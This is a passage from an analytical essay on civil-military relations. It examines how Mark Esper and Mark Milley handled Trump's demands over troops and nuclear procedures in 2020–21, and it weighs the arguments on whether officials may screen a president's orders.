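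Barr's version is closer to Esper's than the word "false" suggests. Both men remembered that the three advisers wanted regular troops only as a last resort, and the phrase "at that point" is consistent with Trump wanting them soon. Barr had reasons to play down the quarrel, since he still served Trump and defended the clearing of the square in the same interview. But he was a witness, and he spoke within a week of the meeting, while Esper's detailed public account came 23 months later.

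In a statement to *60 Minutes*, Trump denied the remark about shooting. He called it "a complete lie" and said ten witnesses could back him up, but named none of them in the part CBS broadcast. Esper had sent all or part of his manuscript to more than two dozen senior officers, Pentagon civilians and Cabinet members. CBS spoke to six of them, who said what they had read was accurate. According to Axios' *Scoop*, some of the readers had seen what Esper saw, but it is not public whether any of the six were in the Oval Office on 1 June or had read that passage.

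The journalist Michael Bender had reported in a 2021 book that Trump repeatedly called for law enforcement to shoot protesters during heated Oval Office meetings. That makes the remark more plausible, though Bender's account concerned police and Esper's concerned soldiers. Esper also told the House committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, where lying would have been a crime, that he and others had to dissuade Trump from using active-duty troops. Stars and Stripes' *Trump asked about troops to quell racial protests* (2022) reported this testimony from the transcript.

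On this evidence, Trump very probably pressed for active-duty troops in Washington and met resistance. The exact wording of his remarks about shooting protesters depends more on Esper's account. Only Trump knows how close he came to giving an order. Esper had worked with him for almost a year, but had only an impression that one was coming.

### Arguing, and offering the National Guard instead

Arguing with the president was the least unusual thing Esper did. In a passage quoted in Salon's *Can't you just shoot them?* (2022), he wrote that opposing the idea "wasn't a difficult decision" but that he had to "walk Trump back without creating the mess I was trying to avoid". A flat refusal might have provoked the order. Barr also objected, and his objection may have counted for as much as Esper's, since he was the government's chief lawyer and invoking the Insurrection Act was a legal question.

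Esper suffered little more than a share of the abuse for arguing against the order, but his argument probably would not have restrained Trump for long without an alternative. Trump wanted large numbers of uniformed troops in the streets, and the National Guard could supply them. The federal government paid for the units that other states sent to Washington, but they stayed under their governors' command, so the Posse Comitatus Act did not apply to them. Trump could therefore have his show of force without invoking the Insurrection Act.

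Esper used the same technique on other occasions. He told *60 Minutes* that Trump had at least twice suggested firing missiles into Mexico to attack drug cartels. Esper said he would acknowledge Trump's motive, explain the objections and propose something else. He also said a fellow Cabinet member later recalled overhearing one of these conversations. Trump declined to comment on the story.

Esper's offer of the National Guard depended on governors, whom he could not command. The president controls the District's Guard, but troops from the states could come only if their governors agreed to send them. Eleven states sent troops, and over several days the force grew to a little more than 5,000. Some governors refused, and if more had, Esper would have had fewer troops to offer and Trump would have had a better argument for using the 82nd Airborne.

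Esper also defended the Guard on its merits, telling the committee that its members come from the communities they serve and that many have the training and equipment for civil disturbances. Representative Andy Kim replied that only about 5 percent of the 5,100 Guard members who served in Washington were military police or security forces. Esper called the point fair but said that one has to use what is available. On Monday night, a medical helicopter of the District's Guard hovered low over protesters, and Esper ordered an inquiry into that as well. Using the Guard kept active-duty soldiers off the streets but still put thousands of lightly prepared soldiers there.

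The episode also left the Pentagon more cautious about sending the Guard. In mid-June, Esper, Milley, McCarthy and the commander of the District's Guard met to discuss what had gone wrong, according to the House January 6 Committee. McCarthy came to insist that no civilian agency could give Guard troops a new task without his approval or, in some cases, the secretary of defense's. That gave the Pentagon firmer control over its troops but would slow them down in an emergency.

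### Keeping active-duty troops outside the city

Esper and Milley have given several reasons for moving the 1,700 troops. Milley told the committee that he had recommended putting them on alert, and the 315th Airlift Wing's *No place for racism, discrimination in US military, Milley says* adds that there was a shortage of Guard troops at first. Esper told Congress in writing that he wanted to give the president options in case the crisis got worse. According to CBS News, he wrote in his memoir that he sent for part of the 82nd to placate Trump.

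All of these may be true. A prudent planner might put some troops on alert after three nights of riots, and the same move might calm an angry president. But Esper answered Congress while Trump could still dismiss him, and declined to reveal what advice he had given. He could hardly have told a congressional committee that he had moved paratroopers to placate Trump. That motive also reflects least well on him as a planner, which is some reason to believe it.

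If it was a concession, it was risky, because it brought soldiers much closer to the city even as it let Trump see the Army responding and kept them out of the streets. A deployment from Fort Bragg would have taken at least hours, which might have given his advisers time to argue with him again. By Wednesday the Army's 3rd Infantry Regiment, based just across the river from Washington, was on 30-minute alert, according to Baldor. If Trump had invoked the Insurrection Act that afternoon, he could have had soldiers in the city almost at once.

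The troops' presence also contradicted Esper's message. Smith wrote to Esper that week to ask how many active-duty soldiers had moved and what the plans were for using them, Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* reported. McCarthy said the Pentagon did not intend to bring them into the city but thought it prudent to keep a reserve "on a short string".

### The press conference

Esper made his objection public on Wednesday morning. In Rev's *Secretary of Defense Mark Esper Press Conference Transcript* (2020), he praises the Guard at length, calling it best suited to the work, before opposing use of the Insurrection Act. He limited his objection to the situation at the time, and neither questioned Trump's authority to invoke the Act nor said that he would disobey if Trump did. In July he told the House committee that he saw no compelling reason to change the law, and reminded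 its members that presidents had used it to protect Black students in Little Rock in 1957 and civil rights marchers in Alabama in 1965.

Esper told *60 Minutes* that Trump thought Esper had taken away his authority to use the Insurrection Act by publicly opposing its use. Esper conceded that "at a political level" he might have. If Trump then invoked the Act, Congress and the courts would know that his own secretary of defense had opposed it. Esper said Trump also knew that "I wasn't gonna go along with him."

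Esper's statement probably made it harder for Trump to give the order, but the order was already becoming less likely, so it is hard to say how much the statement changed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), it seemed to have weakened Trump's threat. But Axios' *Esper catches White House off guard with opposition to military use* notes that Trump was already reported on Tuesday to be backing away from using the military, though he had not ruled it out. In a television interview on Wednesday he threatened to "take care of" the protests in New York himself, then said he did not think he would have to send troops. Milley had already been advising that police and the Guard could cope, and he told the House committee that measures to calm the situation, such as having troops remove helmets and weapons, took effect on 2 and 3 June.

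The consequences for Esper are clearer. Trump confronted him in the Oval Office that day, in front of Barr, Milley and Vice President Mike Pence, and privately asked advisers whether Esper could still do his job, according to *A mockery of our Constitution* (Wingrove and Jacobs, 2020). The White House press secretary would say only that "as of right now, Secretary Esper is still Secretary Esper". One of Wingrove and Jacobs's sources thought the anger soon passed. Esper believed he kept his job because firing him might have hurt Trump's chances of reelection, and Trump dismissed him six days after the November vote.

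Esper's reversal over the paratroopers looks like one of the concessions he made in opposing the use of active-duty troops. McCarthy said Esper had changed the order after the White House meeting and further talks inside the Pentagon, to keep enough support nearby. That may have been the official reason, but Esper had said that morning that the situation did not call for active-duty troops, and by the afternoon he was keeping 200 of them whom the Pentagon had just told to leave. Most likely, he agreed to keep the troops nearby so that he would not have to agree to use them.

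### The "battlespace" and the walk to the church

Many people who opposed using troops did not see Esper as their ally that week. James Miller, a former under secretary of defense for policy, resigned from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, and told Esper in a public letter that Esper had violated his oath on 1 June. Breaking Defense's *Esper Opposes Active Duty Troop Use As Military Decry Racism, Floyd’s Death* quotes the letter and reports that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said Esper should resign. James Mattis, Esper's predecessor as secretary, wrote that Americans must reject any view of their cities as a "battlespace" for the military to dominate.

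Esper replied that "battlespace" was everyday military language for a bounded area of operations and did not refer to people. He said he had used it while praising Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota for sending out enough Guard troops to restore order, which he wanted other governors to do too. He added that in retrospect he would have chosen other words. The explanation fits his effort to find Guard troops that day, and it means he used his most damaging phrase while promoting the alternative to the 82nd. It does not make the phrase harmless, because the governors were listening to a secretary of defense whose president was threatening to send in the Army.

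His explanation of the walk to the church is weaker, because it changed. On Tuesday he told NBC News, "I didn't know where I was going," and said he had wanted to see the damage in the park. On Wednesday he said he had known they were going to the church, but not that Trump planned to pose for pictures there or how the police meant to clear the square. In 2022 he told *60 Minutes* that he had asked Trump where they were going, that Trump had ignored him, and that he realized on the way that they had "been duped". He admitted that joining the president was a mistake. One can reconcile these versions with some effort, but they are a reason to be cautious about Esper's memory or candor where his own reputation is at stake.

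Milley had walked with them in combat fatigues. An official told CBS News that Milley had changed out of his dress uniform because he expected a long night at the command post. Former officers objected that the chairman, who has no command authority over troops, should not have looked like a commander in the field. On Wednesday Milley sent a memo to senior commanders reminding them of their oath to the Constitution and of Americans' rights to free speech and peaceful assembly. On 11 June he publicly apologized in a recorded address to National Defense University graduates, saying that he should not have been there and that his presence had created a perception of the military involved in politics. At the July hearing, Representative Seth Moulton, a former Marine, called the apology an act of moral courage.

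Other critics objected to Esper's silence. The Intercept (2022) pointed out that he had waited nearly two years to reveal that Trump had urged him to have soldiers shoot protesters. Esper answered on *60 Minutes* that if he had spoken out, Trump would have fired him and replaced him with a loyalist. His fear was reasonable, but he kept quiet through the 2020 election. Voters had heard him oppose using the troops, and they might have wanted to know what he says Trump wanted the troops to do.

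### Why it matters that no order came

Critics called Esper disloyal for frustrating the president's wishes. He replied, "I never disobeyed a direct order from the president of the United States," and added that he was fortunate Trump often did not give direct orders. As far as the public record shows, he disobeyed no direct order that week. "Can't you just shoot them?" is a question, and even a loud demand in a meeting is not yet an order that anyone has a duty to carry out. Until the president decides, the secretary of defense is supposed to tell him if he is about to make a mistake.

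If Trump had signed a proclamation under the Insurrection Act, Esper would have lost most of his legal objection. He would have had to carry out the deployment, resign, or obstruct it, and obstructing it would have required officers willing to risk a court-martial. Soldiers would still have had to refuse an order to shoot protesters who threatened no one, because such an order is manifestly unlawful. But by then they would already have been in the streets, and the decision to refuse would have fallen to young paratroopers facing a crowd.

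Acting early spared everyone that choice, but it did not reduce the president's power. Trump could have invoked the Act the next day or the next month, and Esper had no means of stopping him. The method therefore works only if a president discusses the order with people who disagree before signing a proclamation, and can be persuaded to drop or delay it.

Esper was giving advice that week when he argued in the Oval Office and recommended the Guard. Moving paratroopers was closer to informal screening if he did it to placate Trump, because the move would then have been meant to forestall an order while looking like a step toward carrying it out. The press conference is harder to classify. Esper spoke openly, and Trump could have fired him for it, but the press conference also put public pressure on a decision that the law leaves to the president.

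After that week, Esper and Milley agreed on four things to prevent before the election: strategic retreats, unnecessary wars, politicization of the military and misuse of the military. They called these the "Four No's," and Esper said the two men judged events against the list for the next five or six months. A secretary may argue against a retreat, but presidents are entitled to order one, and Esper and Milley had decided in advance to prevent it.

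## Insisting on procedure and reassuring an adversary, as Milley did in 2020 and 2021

One of the four things Esper and Milley had agreed to prevent was an unnecessary war. In October 2020 they came to think that China might accidentally enter one because it wrongly expected an American attack. Milley spoke by video link to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October and again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. Both times, he told Li that no attack was coming. Later on 8 January, he called in officers from the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, and went over the nuclear launch procedure with them.

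Most Americans first heard of these events in September 2021 from *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. *Woodward/Costa book*, by Gangel, Herb and Stuart, summarized it for CNN before publication. Woodward and Costa, drawing on more than 200 interviews, write that Milley was certain Trump was in serious mental decline, feared Trump might "go rogue", and took secret steps to limit what Trump could order. Milley gave his own version on 28 September to the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had summoned him about the withdrawal from Afghanistan (*Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conclusion of Military Operations in Afghanistan*, 2021). He said that the calls and the meeting were ordinary parts of his job, and he submitted memoranda to support this.

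### The fears in Beijing and the October call

Milley's memorandum on the calls, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, traces the Chinese fears back to August 2020. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was protesting about American activity near Chinese territory, and Chinese scholars worried that Trump would provoke a conflict to win the election. By late September, Chinese state media were speculating about an "October Surprise". In mid-October the PLA accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea, and on 21 October foreign media claimed that all five PLA regional commands were on high alert.

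On 22 October Esper discussed the situation with Milley and Admiral Davidson, who led American forces in the Indo-Pacific, and told Milley to contact Li. One of Esper's deputies had spoken to a Chinese counterpart two days earlier. On 29 October a PLA spokesman said publicly that Esper had assured China that the United States had no plans to start a military crisis. If this timeline is right, Milley called Li the next day to repeat an assurance that China had already received from Esper and made public. In the October call, Milley was carrying out Esper's policy, not acting on his own as the book portrays him.

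Some former Trump officials disputed the premise. The Washington Times (2021) quoted an unnamed one as saying that "no one was aware of any such intelligence", even from the President's Daily Brief, the classified report prepared for the president and his closest aides. The official added that the calls would have undermined a policy of pressing Beijing on many fronts. The day after the Senate hearing, Representative Mike Turner told Milley that he had kept the intelligence from the president, the Cabinet and Congress and had handled it himself "with a phone call". In the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Milley replied that he had the intelligence with him and guaranteed that it had gone into the daily brief and to the vice president, the secretary of defense and the director of the CIA, among others.

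China's fear was probably real, since some of the signs Milley listed were public. Sources who spoke to the South China Morning Post also described Chinese commanders as unsure how to react to American moves in the South China Sea. One said that Beijing had told its troops there "not to fire the first shot" after Esper and the Chinese defense minister spoke in August. This suggests Beijing was trying to avoid a war, though a frightened government could still misread an exercise. Releasing the daily briefs would show whether Trump's advisers read the intelligence. Milley had more to lose than they did if he was wrong, because he made a checkable claim to Congress under his own name.

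### The January call and Miller's denial

The second call was also arranged before the attack on the Capitol, which counts against the idea that Milley made it in a panic over the attack. On 1 November he had told his staff to arrange another call with Li before the 20th, but none took place that month. On 31 December the PLA asked for a call on either 8 or 15 January, and two days before the riot the two sides settled on the 8th. The Pentagon's China office reviewed Milley's talking points on 5 January.

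The riot may still have affected what Milley said. The Federalist (2021), relaying a Fox News report on the book, quotes him as telling Li, "We are 100% steady. Everything's fine. But democracy can be sloppy sometimes." Eleven people sat in on that call and eight on the October one. Milley told the senators that his staff had circulated a summary of the January call the same day. He said he had informed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and White House Chief of Staff Mark Meadows shortly afterwards, and then briefed Acting Secretary of Defense Christopher Miller. He did not name Trump among the people he had informed.

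Miller, who had replaced Esper when Trump dismissed him on 9 November, responded to the book's claims in a statement to Fox News. He said he "did not and would not ever authorize" secret calls to Li, called them a "disgraceful and unprecedented act of insubordination", and demanded that Milley resign immediately. He also correctly pointed out that the chairman may not command forces, but Milley was not commanding forces by talking to a foreign general.

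His denial does not apply to the October call, because Esper was still secretary then. It also conflicts less with Milley's account of the January call than it first appears to. Milley said that Miller's staff had helped to arrange that call, and that on 14 December Miller had approved a framework for relations with the Chinese military in which the chairman's talks with his counterpart were a priority. He did not claim that Miller had personally approved the call. Both men could be telling the truth if Miller approved the general policy in December and gave no thought to a particular call in January. An acting secretary ought to know in advance that his chairman is about to tell China, two days after a riot at the Capitol, that the United States will not attack. If Miller did not know, either his own staff or Milley should have told him. But the call was not secret from the civilians in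 the Pentagon, since the secretary's staff had helped to prepare it. James Joyner, who had first condemned Milley on his blog, concluded a day later in Outside the Beltway's *Milley and Woodward Revisited* that the calls were secret only in that they were classified.

### The promise to call ahead

In the book's most damaging passage, Milley reminded Li that they had known each other for five years and promised, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time," according to the *Washington Post* report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Milley's Soft Coup*. Joyner's first reaction was that a chairman who actually warned China of an attack would be committing "literal treason".

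Senator Dan Sullivan read those words to Milley and asked if they were true. Milley did not answer yes or no. He said he had told Li that the two governments would communicate a great deal before any attack and that Chinese intelligence would detect it. "I will probably call you," he recalled saying. "Everybody will be calling you." He then told Li again that no attack was coming. Senator Rick Scott asked whether he would ever warn the Chinese military that a president was ready to attack, and Milley said, "Of course I would not." According to Task & Purpose (2021), he told the House committee the next day that he would not "tip off any enemy" about an actual plan.

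So Milley admits that he spoke of calling Li before a war. The book presents this as a promise to warn Li, but Milley says he was arguing that wars between great powers do not come without warning, so China had no reason to prepare for one that night. A source quoted by Axios, and reproduced by Joyner, remembered something like Milley's version: "We'll both know if we're going to war." Two people familiar with the conversations also told Seligman and Lippman (2021, *Claims that top US general Mark Milley made 'secret' calls to Chinese*) that the book's claims were greatly exaggerated. These sources may have been Milley's friends or subordinates, and they were speaking while he was under attack.

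The practical arrangements also make a secret warning unlikely. Milley wrote that he could reach Li only over a dedicated video link, which his staff had to book through the American embassy in Beijing. The October call took four days to set up, and the January call took eight. His staff listened to every call, and the secretary of defense's staff took part in the preparations. To warn Li of a surprise attack, Milley would have needed Pentagon civilians to help arrange the call, and the attack would probably have been over before the two men spoke.

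The quotation most likely comes close to something Milley said but omits the surrounding sentences that made it a reassurance. This would fit the writer Tanner Colby's criticism of Woodward, which Joyner cites. Colby spent a year re-reporting one of Woodward's earlier books and found that Woodward usually recorded events more or less as they had happened but mangled their meaning. A transcript would settle the question. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked the Pentagon for the transcripts on 17 September, and Turner asked Milley for one at the House hearing.

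### Acting on China's fears

The calls to Li were a different kind of check from the ones Schlesinger and Esper attempted. Schlesinger wanted to intercept an order from Nixon, and Esper wanted to keep Trump from giving one. In October 2020 the danger was that Chinese commanders who expected an attack would raise their readiness, mistake an American patrol for the start of it, and shoot. This could have happened without any order from Trump, so blocking his orders would not have reduced the risk. Nothing Milley said to Li could have stopped or delayed an order from Trump.

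Milley's calls also depended on whether Li, a Chinese general, believed him, whereas Schlesinger had needed American generals to obey him. Li had some reason for doubt, since a chairman has no say over whether his country goes to war, and one who was hiding a planned attack would offer the same reassurances. Esper's assurances and the other talks that month probably made Milley more believable, because several Americans were telling several Chinese officials the same thing.

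It is hard to know whether the calls worked. China did not attack, but nobody has shown that it was about to. The PLA's request for the January call suggests it found the channel useful, was still worried, or both. Milley's timeline ends with reports on 30 January that the PLA was lowering its readiness. Joe Biden had been president for ten days by then, which may explain the lower readiness better than anything Milley had said.

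When Milley told Li that Trump had no intention of attacking, he was passing on the policy of the government he served. He said he was certain of that intention and faithful to it. This was not informal screening, because Esper had assigned him the task and he was not obstructing anything Trump wanted. If he privately feared that Trump might attack, as the book suggests, he was giving Li an assurance that only Trump could keep. A surprise attack would then have made that assurance deceptive, and Li would have had little reason to believe the next chairman.

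A real promise to warn Li would have been far more serious than anything Schlesinger or Esper is known to have done. Schlesinger's arrangement, if it had succeeded, would have left troops in their barracks. Because Trump did not know of the promise to Li, it could not have deterred him from ordering an attack. It could only have given the Chinese time to prepare after he had ordered one. That could have got American crews killed, and a Chinese commander might have decided to fire first, starting the war Milley wanted to avoid.

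### Pelosi's question

After Milley's second call with Li, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic speaker of the House, telephoned him about Trump's power to launch nuclear weapons. Woodward and Costa obtained a transcript of the call. Gangel and colleagues report that Pelosi said if officials could not stop Trump from an assault on the Capitol, nobody knew what else he might do. "You know he's crazy," she told Milley. "He's been crazy for a long time." Milley replied, "Madam Speaker, I agree with you on everything."

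In his memorandum on the Pelosi call, Milley wrote only that she had made "various personal references characterizing the President". He told the senators that he had told her he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He may have said both that and "I agree with you on everything". The second remark may have been his considered opinion, or he may have said it to calm an angry speaker of the House. Joyner thought that if Milley meant it, he had at best been unprofessional and may have broken the military law against contemptuous words about the president.

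Milley repeatedly assured Pelosi that there was "no chance of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch". This did not cover the case she was worried about, a launch ordered by a disturbed president. Such a launch would not be accidental, and it would be authorized because the president is the one who authorizes launches. The order could also be reckless without being plainly illegal. Milley was on an unclassified line and could not have explained much more, but he seems to have taken her question more seriously than his answer suggests, because he then called the meeting.

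### A reminder or an instruction

Woodward and Costa describe a secret meeting in Milley's Pentagon office to review the process for military action, including a nuclear launch. They write that he told the senior officers who ran the war room not to take orders from anyone unless he was involved. He said, "No matter what you are told, you do the procedure," and added that he was part of the procedure. He looked each of the officers in the eye and asked whether they understood. Each said yes, and Milley "considered it an oath".

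Milley described a short meeting with the vice chairman, a watch officer from the war room, and the Joint Staff's directors of intelligence and operations, among others. He said its purpose was "to refresh on these procedures, which we practice daily at the action officer level". He denied trying to change the process or insert himself into the chain of command. He wrote that presidential directive and Pentagon instruction placed him "in the chain of communication" to fulfill his statutory role as the president's adviser. He also cited the Unified Command Plan, which Trump had signed and which sets out the combatant commands' responsibilities. Under the plan, communications between the president and the combatant commanders go through the chairman "unless otherwise directed".

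The words that Woodward and Costa quote are consistent with either account. An officer who tells his staff to follow the procedure, and correctly adds that he is part of it, is giving them a reminder. Milley also had more standing to give that reminder than his lack of command authority suggests, because the chairman operates the system that the war room belongs to and issues the emergency procedures that its officers follow. Adam Silverman, a commentator whom Joyner quotes, argued that Milley had merely clarified existing doctrine.

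It is harder to explain why senior officers had to confirm one by one that they had understood a routine refresher. Milley's spokesman said on 15 September 2021 that the meeting was a response to "media reporting" about nuclear procedures, but Milley's memorandum places it right after Pelosi's call. Milley wrote that he had told Miller about her call immediately, but did not mention telling him about the meeting. According to the book, Milley also told the service chiefs that day to watch everything "all the time", and gave similar advice to the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency. That advice could have been ordinary vigilance against foreign enemies during a crisis at home, but taken with the other evidence, it looks more as if Milley thought the danger might come from the White House.

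The book's account of Milley's state of mind probably came at least partly from Milley. He admitted to the senators that he had spoken to Woodward for the book, though not to Costa. Few other people could have known that he regarded the officers' answers as an oath. Joyner found the book more believable because other reporters had described similar conduct, such as Milley's discussion with the Joint Chiefs of a plan to resist illegal orders. But Milley told the senators he had also spoken to other authors, so these accounts may not be independent.

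The two versions can be reconciled if Milley reminded the officers of a real procedure because he feared what Trump might do. It is unclear whether he also told them that the president may leave the chairman out. If he said that orders normally come through the chairman, he described the procedure correctly. If he told them to take no order without him, as the book reports, that would have been informal screening, because he would have made his involvement mandatory when the president could waive it. "No matter what you are told" supports this reading if he meant it literally, since the officers might be told that the president wanted Milley left out. But he may only have meant that they should not let anyone rush them.

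Woodward and Costa write that Milley knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger". According to the *Post*'s report on the book, Schlesinger told officers to check with both him and the chairman, but neither of the two chiefs who described the 1974 request remembered it that way. Joyner objected that a chairman cannot do what a secretary can, because the secretary is second in command of the armed forces and the chairman commands nobody. A president may lawfully bypass either, so the two men were closer in that respect than Joyner allows. But a general who held back an order because Schlesinger told him to, unlike an officer who did so for Milley, could at least have said that he was obeying a superior in the chain of command.

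### If Trump had left Milley out

Suppose Trump had contacted the war room that week and chosen an attack plan. By Milley's account, the procedure requires a decision conference, the call that brings in the chairman and a lawyer. If he was right, a trained officer would have called him whether or not they had attended the meeting in his office on 8 January. The reminder would therefore have made no difference as long as Trump followed the usual steps.

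If Trump had told the officer not to call Milley, the officer would have had to weigh that instruction against what Milley had recently told him. The president may direct communications by another route, and Milley, though a four-star general, had no authority to countermand him. Because the launch procedures are classified, outsiders cannot tell whether a president may also dispense with the conference. The officer would probably have telephoned Milley anyway, or the vice chairman, who had also been at the meeting. A call takes little time, and an officer who had just promised to make one would find it hard not to. He could also have told Trump that he was following procedure, which is easier than telling a president that he seems unwell.

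Milley could then have joined the conversation, asked what the strike was for, and had a lawyer explain why it might be illegal. That might have stopped a president who was angry or confused. If Trump had insisted, Milley would have had no power to tell the officer to wait. The officer would have had to transmit the order or refuse it on his own judgment, and the law would have protected his refusal only if the order was unlawful.

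The officers at the meeting also could not have covered every route an order might take. Milley named one watch officer in his memorandum, but the war room works around the clock, so the person on duty when Trump called might have heard about the meeting secondhand or not at all. Milley did not list the head of Strategic Command as a participant. If Trump had called that commander directly, the commander would have had to judge the order's legality himself, as Lindsay Cohn told Greenberg and Jacobson. Joyner thought the commander would balk at a nuclear first strike that came out of the blue and demand more information. If he did, it would be because of his own training and position, not Milley's meeting.

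The meeting therefore added a little to the existing procedure. Afterward, someone was more likely to telephone Milley, and a nervous officer may have found it easier to pause. The meeting could not give Milley a veto, and it could not discourage Trump from giving an order, since he had no reason to know about it.

Milley had already dealt with an order that Trump signed without consulting his senior advisers. On 11 November 2020 he received a signed instruction to withdraw all American forces from Somalia by 31 December and from Afghanistan by 15 January. According to Gangel and colleagues, the book attributes it to two Trump loyalists who had drafted it in secret. Milley told the House committee that he went to the White House and discussed the costs, risks and feasibility with officials there, though not with Trump. Six days after the first order, he received a new one, which left 2,500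 troops in Afghanistan. Trump's aides had cut Milley out of the drafting, but he still received the order, and he had time to argue because a withdrawal takes weeks to carry out. If Trump had ordered a nuclear launch in January 2021, a call from the war room would have given Milley a few minutes at most.

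## Whether officials may screen a president's orders

Americans who judge Schlesinger, Esper and Milley often start from what they think of Nixon or Trump. The political scientists Ronald Krebs, Robert Ralston and Aaron Rapport found this habit in public opinion during Trump's presidency. They write, in a passage quoted by Dunlap (2023) in *Return to Sender?*, that Democrats were more likely to distrust the military but distrusted Trump even more, and hoped the armed forces would check him. An argument for screening also has to hold for presidents one admires, because a later official may distrust one of them.

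An official has a stronger case for resisting a president's order if he has legal authority over it, if the order is unlawful and not merely unwise, and if he acts openly. None of the three officials meets all three conditions, though Esper comes closest.

### Authority, lawfulness and openness in the three cases

A secretary of defense is a civilian in the chain of command, so the officers below him must obey his lawful instructions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is neither a civilian nor in that chain. Eight former secretaries and five former chairmen restated the point in War on the Rocks' *To Support and Defend* (2022), a list of sixteen principles for civil-military relations. They put the chairman in the chain of communication as a "best practice", a custom that a president ought to follow but may drop.

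Schlesinger had the authority to screen calls from White House aides but not from Nixon himself, because a defense secretary is unelected and the president can fire him. Esper needed no special authority to argue, and he had the power to move troops to bases near Washington. Milley, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, could only advise.

In *The Good Officer*, Dehn (2022) argues that Milley's reported assurances went well beyond the authority of a principal military adviser. According to *Peril*, Milley told Pelosi that certain procedures would keep a president from ordering a nuclear launch "illegally, immorally, unethically" or without proper certification. He also allegedly said he would "prevent" unwarranted uses of the military at home or abroad, and told the war room's staff to involve him in any order for military action, nuclear or not. If Milley used the word "immorally", he was promising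 Pelosi a protection he could not provide, because no statute lets a chairman stop an order on moral grounds.

An official does not need a theory of screening to refuse an unlawful order, but the duty to refuse is less clear-cut than it sounds. According to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, military law does not define an unlawful order or set a criminal penalty for failing to disobey one, although an officer can still stand trial for a crime he commits under orders. VanLandingham (2026), in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs*, adds that only the military's top leaders have any real room to resist illegal orders. The thirteen signatories of the 2022 statement say the military must carry out lawful orders even if it doubts their wisdom.

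This distinction does little to justify the three officials' actions. Schlesinger wanted to hear about every order that bypassed him, lawful or not. Esper opposed a deployment that Trump could have made lawful by signing a proclamation. If Milley told the war room's officers to take no orders unless he was involved, he was asking them to hold lawful orders too.

The cases are easier to separate by whether the official acts openly. In *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity*, Smith (2025), who teaches at the National War College, approves of what he calls structured dissent. An officer who doubts an order consults a lawyer, takes the concern up the chain of command, asks for clarification in writing and, as a last resort, offers to resign. Smith rejects "resistance", meaning quiet disobedience, bureaucratic delay and circumvention. He argues that it is covert and invites subordinates to behave the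 same way.

Whether the president can find out matters most, because he is the one who can overrule or dismiss the official. Trump was able to confront Esper about his press conference the same day. But if Esper moved the paratroopers to placate Trump, he concealed that purpose from him. Schlesinger's arrangement would have worked best if Nixon never heard of it. Milley's calls to Li fall in between. The historian Richard Kohn told Greenberg and Jacobson that he knew of no written rules for such calls, only a tradition of being careful, protecting secrets and keeping to the policy of the president and the secretary. Milley's spokesman, in a statement reprinted by Outside the Beltway, said that the chairman's staff coordinated all such calls with the Defense Department and other agencies. Nobody has made the same claim about Milley's meeting with the war room's officers.

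An official who screens a president's orders has a motive to keep it secret, because a president who knows about a check will go around it. But secrecy also prevents anyone from correcting the official if he has misjudged the president. Schlesinger benefited the most from secrecy and explained his actions the least until Nixon left office.

### The case against screening

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which shaped how American officers think about their profession, put political neutrality and subordination to civilians at the center of it. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) justifies both on the grounds that officers who declared the republic in danger and refused every lawful order that advanced a policy they thought corrosive would be placing military judgment above the elected government. The argument rests only on the premises that someone must have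 the last word and that in a democracy it should be a person voters can remove, so it applies even when civilians are unwise.

Peter Feaver, the political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, is the scholar most closely associated with a shorter version, that civilians have "a right to be wrong". The 2022 statement contains the same phrase, and Feaver (2022), in *Let's Stop Being Cavalier about Civilian Control of the Military*, disclosed that he had helped draft it. The signatories define the right as one to insist on a policy that turns out to be a mistake, even if others warned against it. They extend it to appointed as well as elected civilians. A general who thinks the secretary of defense is wrong must therefore give way, but the secretary has no such right against the president.

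Screening also makes it hard to know who is responsible for what. If Kissinger's account of the *Mayaguez* raids is correct, Ford believed a strike had taken place when the aircraft had dropped no bombs. A president in that position cannot answer for his decisions, and voters cannot judge him for them, because somebody else changed them without his knowledge.

Kori Schake, a defense scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in *The State and the Soldier* that officers may only carry out civilian orders faithfully or resign, according to the summary in *Why the U.S. Military Has Never Threatened Civilian Governance* (Voss, 2026). Schake considers a system healthy if the president can fire military leaders with impunity and the military will carry out policies it disagrees with. A chairman who instructed officers to hold lawful orders until he joined the call would undermine the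 second condition.

A military can fail Schake's second test without anyone openly defying an order. Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben warned in a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article that officers were increasingly willing to pick and choose among lawful orders. Generals can leave the final decision to a president and still determine much of the outcome by controlling what he hears and how quickly his instructions take effect. Brooks and her colleagues gave as one example Barack Obama's debate over Afghanistan, in which they thought the generals had limited his options.

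*The Process Is Working* (2021), a reply to their article, disputes the example. Obama's secretary of defense, Robert Gates, and his under secretary for policy, Michèle Flournoy, had helped develop the strategy that the generals favored and supported it in public and in private, so the disagreement was between the Pentagon and the White House, with civilians on both sides. This is a fair defense of the generals. It helps Schlesinger less, because diverting a president's orders harms the president just as much when a civilian does it.

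*Who Checks the President? Not the Military* (Rasmussen and Kwan, September 2026) says that elected officials, constitutional institutions and the American people should check contentious policies. That rule is sound for policies, which usually unfold over weeks or years, but Congress would have no time to hold a hearing before a nuclear launch.

Smith warns about what happens when officers get used to the role of guardian. For decades, Turkey's military claimed a special duty to protect the secular state and repeatedly carried out coups in its name. Officers in Egypt in 2013 and in Thailand in 2006 and 2014 said they were defending democracy, and Smith thinks they weakened it each time. He rightly calls these examples "cautionary, not analogies", since neither Schlesinger nor Milley tried to take power. His American example is weaker. He objects to the claim that Milley "needed" to call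 China during the 2020 transition, but Pentagon civilians had helped arrange that call.

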